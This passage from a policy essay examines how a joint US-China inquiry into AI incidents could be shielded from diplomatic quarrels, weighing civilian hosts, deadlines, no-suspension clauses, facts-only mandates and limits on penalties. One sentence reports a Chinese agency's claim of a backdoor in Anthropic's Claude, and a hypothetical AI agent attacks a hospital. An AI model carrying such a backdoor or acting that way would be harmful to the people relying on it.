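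The maritime safety talks that began in 1998 have lasted longer than most. Godek and Elmgren think such dialogues survive when meetings are regular, the scope is narrow and both sides get something practical out of them. Even so, China cancelled the talks in August 2022, and the two militaries did not resume them until April 2024.

That gap of about twenty months is longer than the whole timetable for a joint AI inquiry. Officers who meet to discuss safety at sea can resume their talks after such a gap because the general problem remains, but an inquiry can't wait that long, even if the companies have preserved their logs.

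### The quarrels of 2026

In September 2026, Xiao asked both governments to avoid new sanctions or technology restrictions immediately before a dialogue on AI. The talks in Manhattan later that month at first seemed to follow a similar idea, since they left out chip export controls, which Stanciuc notes Beijing has most consistently wanted to reopen. China therefore could not easily demand chips in return for joining the alert channel.

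It did not stop the chip dispute from returning. On 16 November, three days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, the United States announced further limits on China's access to advanced AI chips, according to BigGo Finance. Xi said at the meeting that relations had been generally stable. It is mildly encouraging that the meeting went ahead, because Beijing might have cancelled it when relations were worse, but this doesn't show whether an inquiry could continue after a similar announcement.

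The next test may come when the trade truce between the two countries expires in January 2027. If one of them sent an alert on 5 December, the joint team's preliminary report would be due on 19 January, when negotiators might be looking for things to bargain with.

Technical claims about AI have already become part of the wider dispute between China and the United States. Xiao describes how China's National Vulnerability Database reported what it called a backdoor in Anthropic's Claude, and Alibaba then banned its staff from using the model. Around the same time, American officials debated whether Chinese companies had copied abilities from leading American models by training on their outputs. Bessent suggested sanctions against Chinese AI companies, and China's commerce ministry accused the United States of double standards.

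Experts could in principle test both claims. For the backdoor, they would need the exact version and the steps that supposedly trigger it. But the two countries had no agreed way to test the claims jointly, so each public could believe its own side. A ban followed one claim and a threat of sanctions followed the other, before anyone from the accused country had examined the evidence. Bessent, who raised the sanctions, also leads the American side of the AI talks, which makes it harder to keep the findings separate from diplomacy.

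### What each protective device would block

Drafters have five main devices for protecting an inquiry from the rest of the relationship. None of them works against every form of linkage.

| Device | Suspension | Trading | Selective leaking | Penalties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Civilian host | Partly, in military quarrels | No | No | No |
| Automatic deadlines | Partly | Partly | Partly | No |
| No-suspension clause | Partly | No | No | No |
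| Facts-only mandate | Slightly | Partly | No | Partly |
| Simultaneous publication | No | Mostly | Mostly | No |

Elmgren and Koh prefer a civilian host because they think political shocks disrupt military institutions more easily than civilian ones. They are probably right, but the suspended climate talks suggest that the benefit is limited. It is smaller still if the civilians are trade officials and the dispute is over tariffs. The technical leads should therefore have their own budget and a direct line to each other, so they can keep working when their ministers aren't speaking.

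Automatic deadlines help because every decision to continue is also a chance to stop. Suppose an inquiry has eight steps, and at each one there is a 10% chance that relations are bad enough for one government to withhold its consent. If these risks are independent, the chance of reaching the end is

0.9⁸ ≈ 0.43

In practice bad months tend to cluster, so the true figure might be somewhat higher. If each step begins on a set date without needing anyone's consent, a government that wants to stop the inquiry has to break a promise in public. A fixed publication date also leaves less time to bargain over the text or leak parts of it.

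A no-suspension clause could be one sentence: "Neither government may delay or suspend an open inquiry because of any other matter." A government determined to stop could invent a technical excuse or ignore the clause, but the clause would still help B interpret what happened. If A sent the experts home and cited the expelled diplomats, B could record a breach, and A couldn't claim to be using a right under the protocol. The clause should also cover hash deposits and preservation. These are among the promises governments are most likely to keep, and keeping them would let the teams resume after a break.

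A facts-only mandate lowers the stakes, much as the no-blame rule does for air accident investigators. It also makes the findings harder to bargain over, because a negotiator can soften a word like "reckless" more easily than a timestamp that both teams have checked. But it can't stop one state from imposing sanctions on the other based on that timestamp.

Simultaneous publication is the best protection against leaks and the trading of findings. Both leads would sign one text in both languages, the chair would deposit a digital fingerprint of that text, and both governments would publish it at the same hour. The governments should not write separate summaries, because after the September summit they did not use the same name for the technology. They should also avoid repeating what the team in Wuhan did when it announced conclusions before its report was ready.

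Rumours about the Dogger Bank findings nearly restarted that crisis. No rule can prevent every leak, but the protocol could make leaking less useful. If a passage from a draft appeared in the press, the chair could publish the whole section within a day, with both teams' comments. An official who leaked one paragraph to embarrass A would then risk making public the findings about B's hospital in the same section.

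### The problem of penalties

None of the five devices deals properly with penalties. Banning penalties outright would be unreasonable, because if A's company caused deaths in B's hospital, B will want to respond and wouldn't sign a protocol that ruled out every response. But penalties can make cooperation irrational for A even when its government had nothing to do with the attack.

Suppose an inquiry would certainly show that the company had been careless, and that B's sanctions for this would cost A 100. If A refuses to cooperate, B imposes the same sanctions 40% of the time. Refusing then costs A an average of

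0.4 × 100 = 40

A would do better to refuse unless B had promised to reduce the penalty for a cooperative government to below 40. If B kept better logs and so imposed sanctions after 80% of refusals, a penalty below 80 would be enough. B could therefore offer a smaller discount if it had good evidence of its own.

The protocol could set a lower ceiling on penalties for a government that met its deadlines and handed over the listed records. It could also bar new penalties over the incident until the preliminary report on day 45, except for whatever B must do to stop an ongoing attack. Domestic politics would make both promises harder to keep, since a legislature may pass sanctions the government didn't ask for.

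The Syrian case shows the risk of drafting rules that link findings to penalties. The Security Council threatened penalties when it created the joint mechanism, so Syria and Russia knew from the start what a finding could lead to. The attacks may have justified the threat, but it can't have encouraged either government to help the investigators.

### When the facts themselves imply blame

The best argument against all these devices is that the separation they protect doesn't exist. If the joint team reports that an account registered to a known front for A's intelligence service ordered the agent into the hospital, everyone will conclude that A was responsible, even though the report doesn't attribute the attack. The Fact-Finding Mission had the same problem in Syria. Witnesses to some of the early chlorine attacks told its inspectors that they had heard helicopters, and at the time only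 the Syrian government flew them.

On this view, a guilty government will see where the facts are leading and obstruct the inquiry early, so a facts-only mandate only makes the dispute start sooner. The Wuhan study supports this. China was willing to discuss animals, markets and frozen food at length, but resisted the one line of research that could have shown a Chinese institution to be responsible, even though the researchers would have been examining laboratory records rather than passing judgment.

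The objection is largely correct about a guilty government. Rules agreed in advance would at most have made the refusals in Syria and Wuhan more conspicuous. The objection is less convincing about everyone else. If A's government didn't send the hospital's agent, the facts would help clear A. Even the joint mechanism in Syria, which had the power to assign blame, found the Islamic State group rather than the government responsible for some attacks. If A is innocent, the more the findings imply about responsibility, the more A gains from having B's own experts sign them.

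Governments also have some choice in how they respond to an implication. B's leaders can read the report, understand who was behind the account, and settle the matter privately because they don't want a war over a pharmacy system. They lose much of that freedom once an official body has named A as the attacker, because their own public will expect a response. Leaving the final conclusion to the governments therefore has some value, even when everyone can guess what it would be.

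The protocol would still need to work if B decided to say publicly who was responsible. B should be free to do so after the report comes out, under its own name and using its own intelligence, while the joint team's text stays unchanged. A could then dispute B's conclusion without rejecting the findings its own experts had signed.
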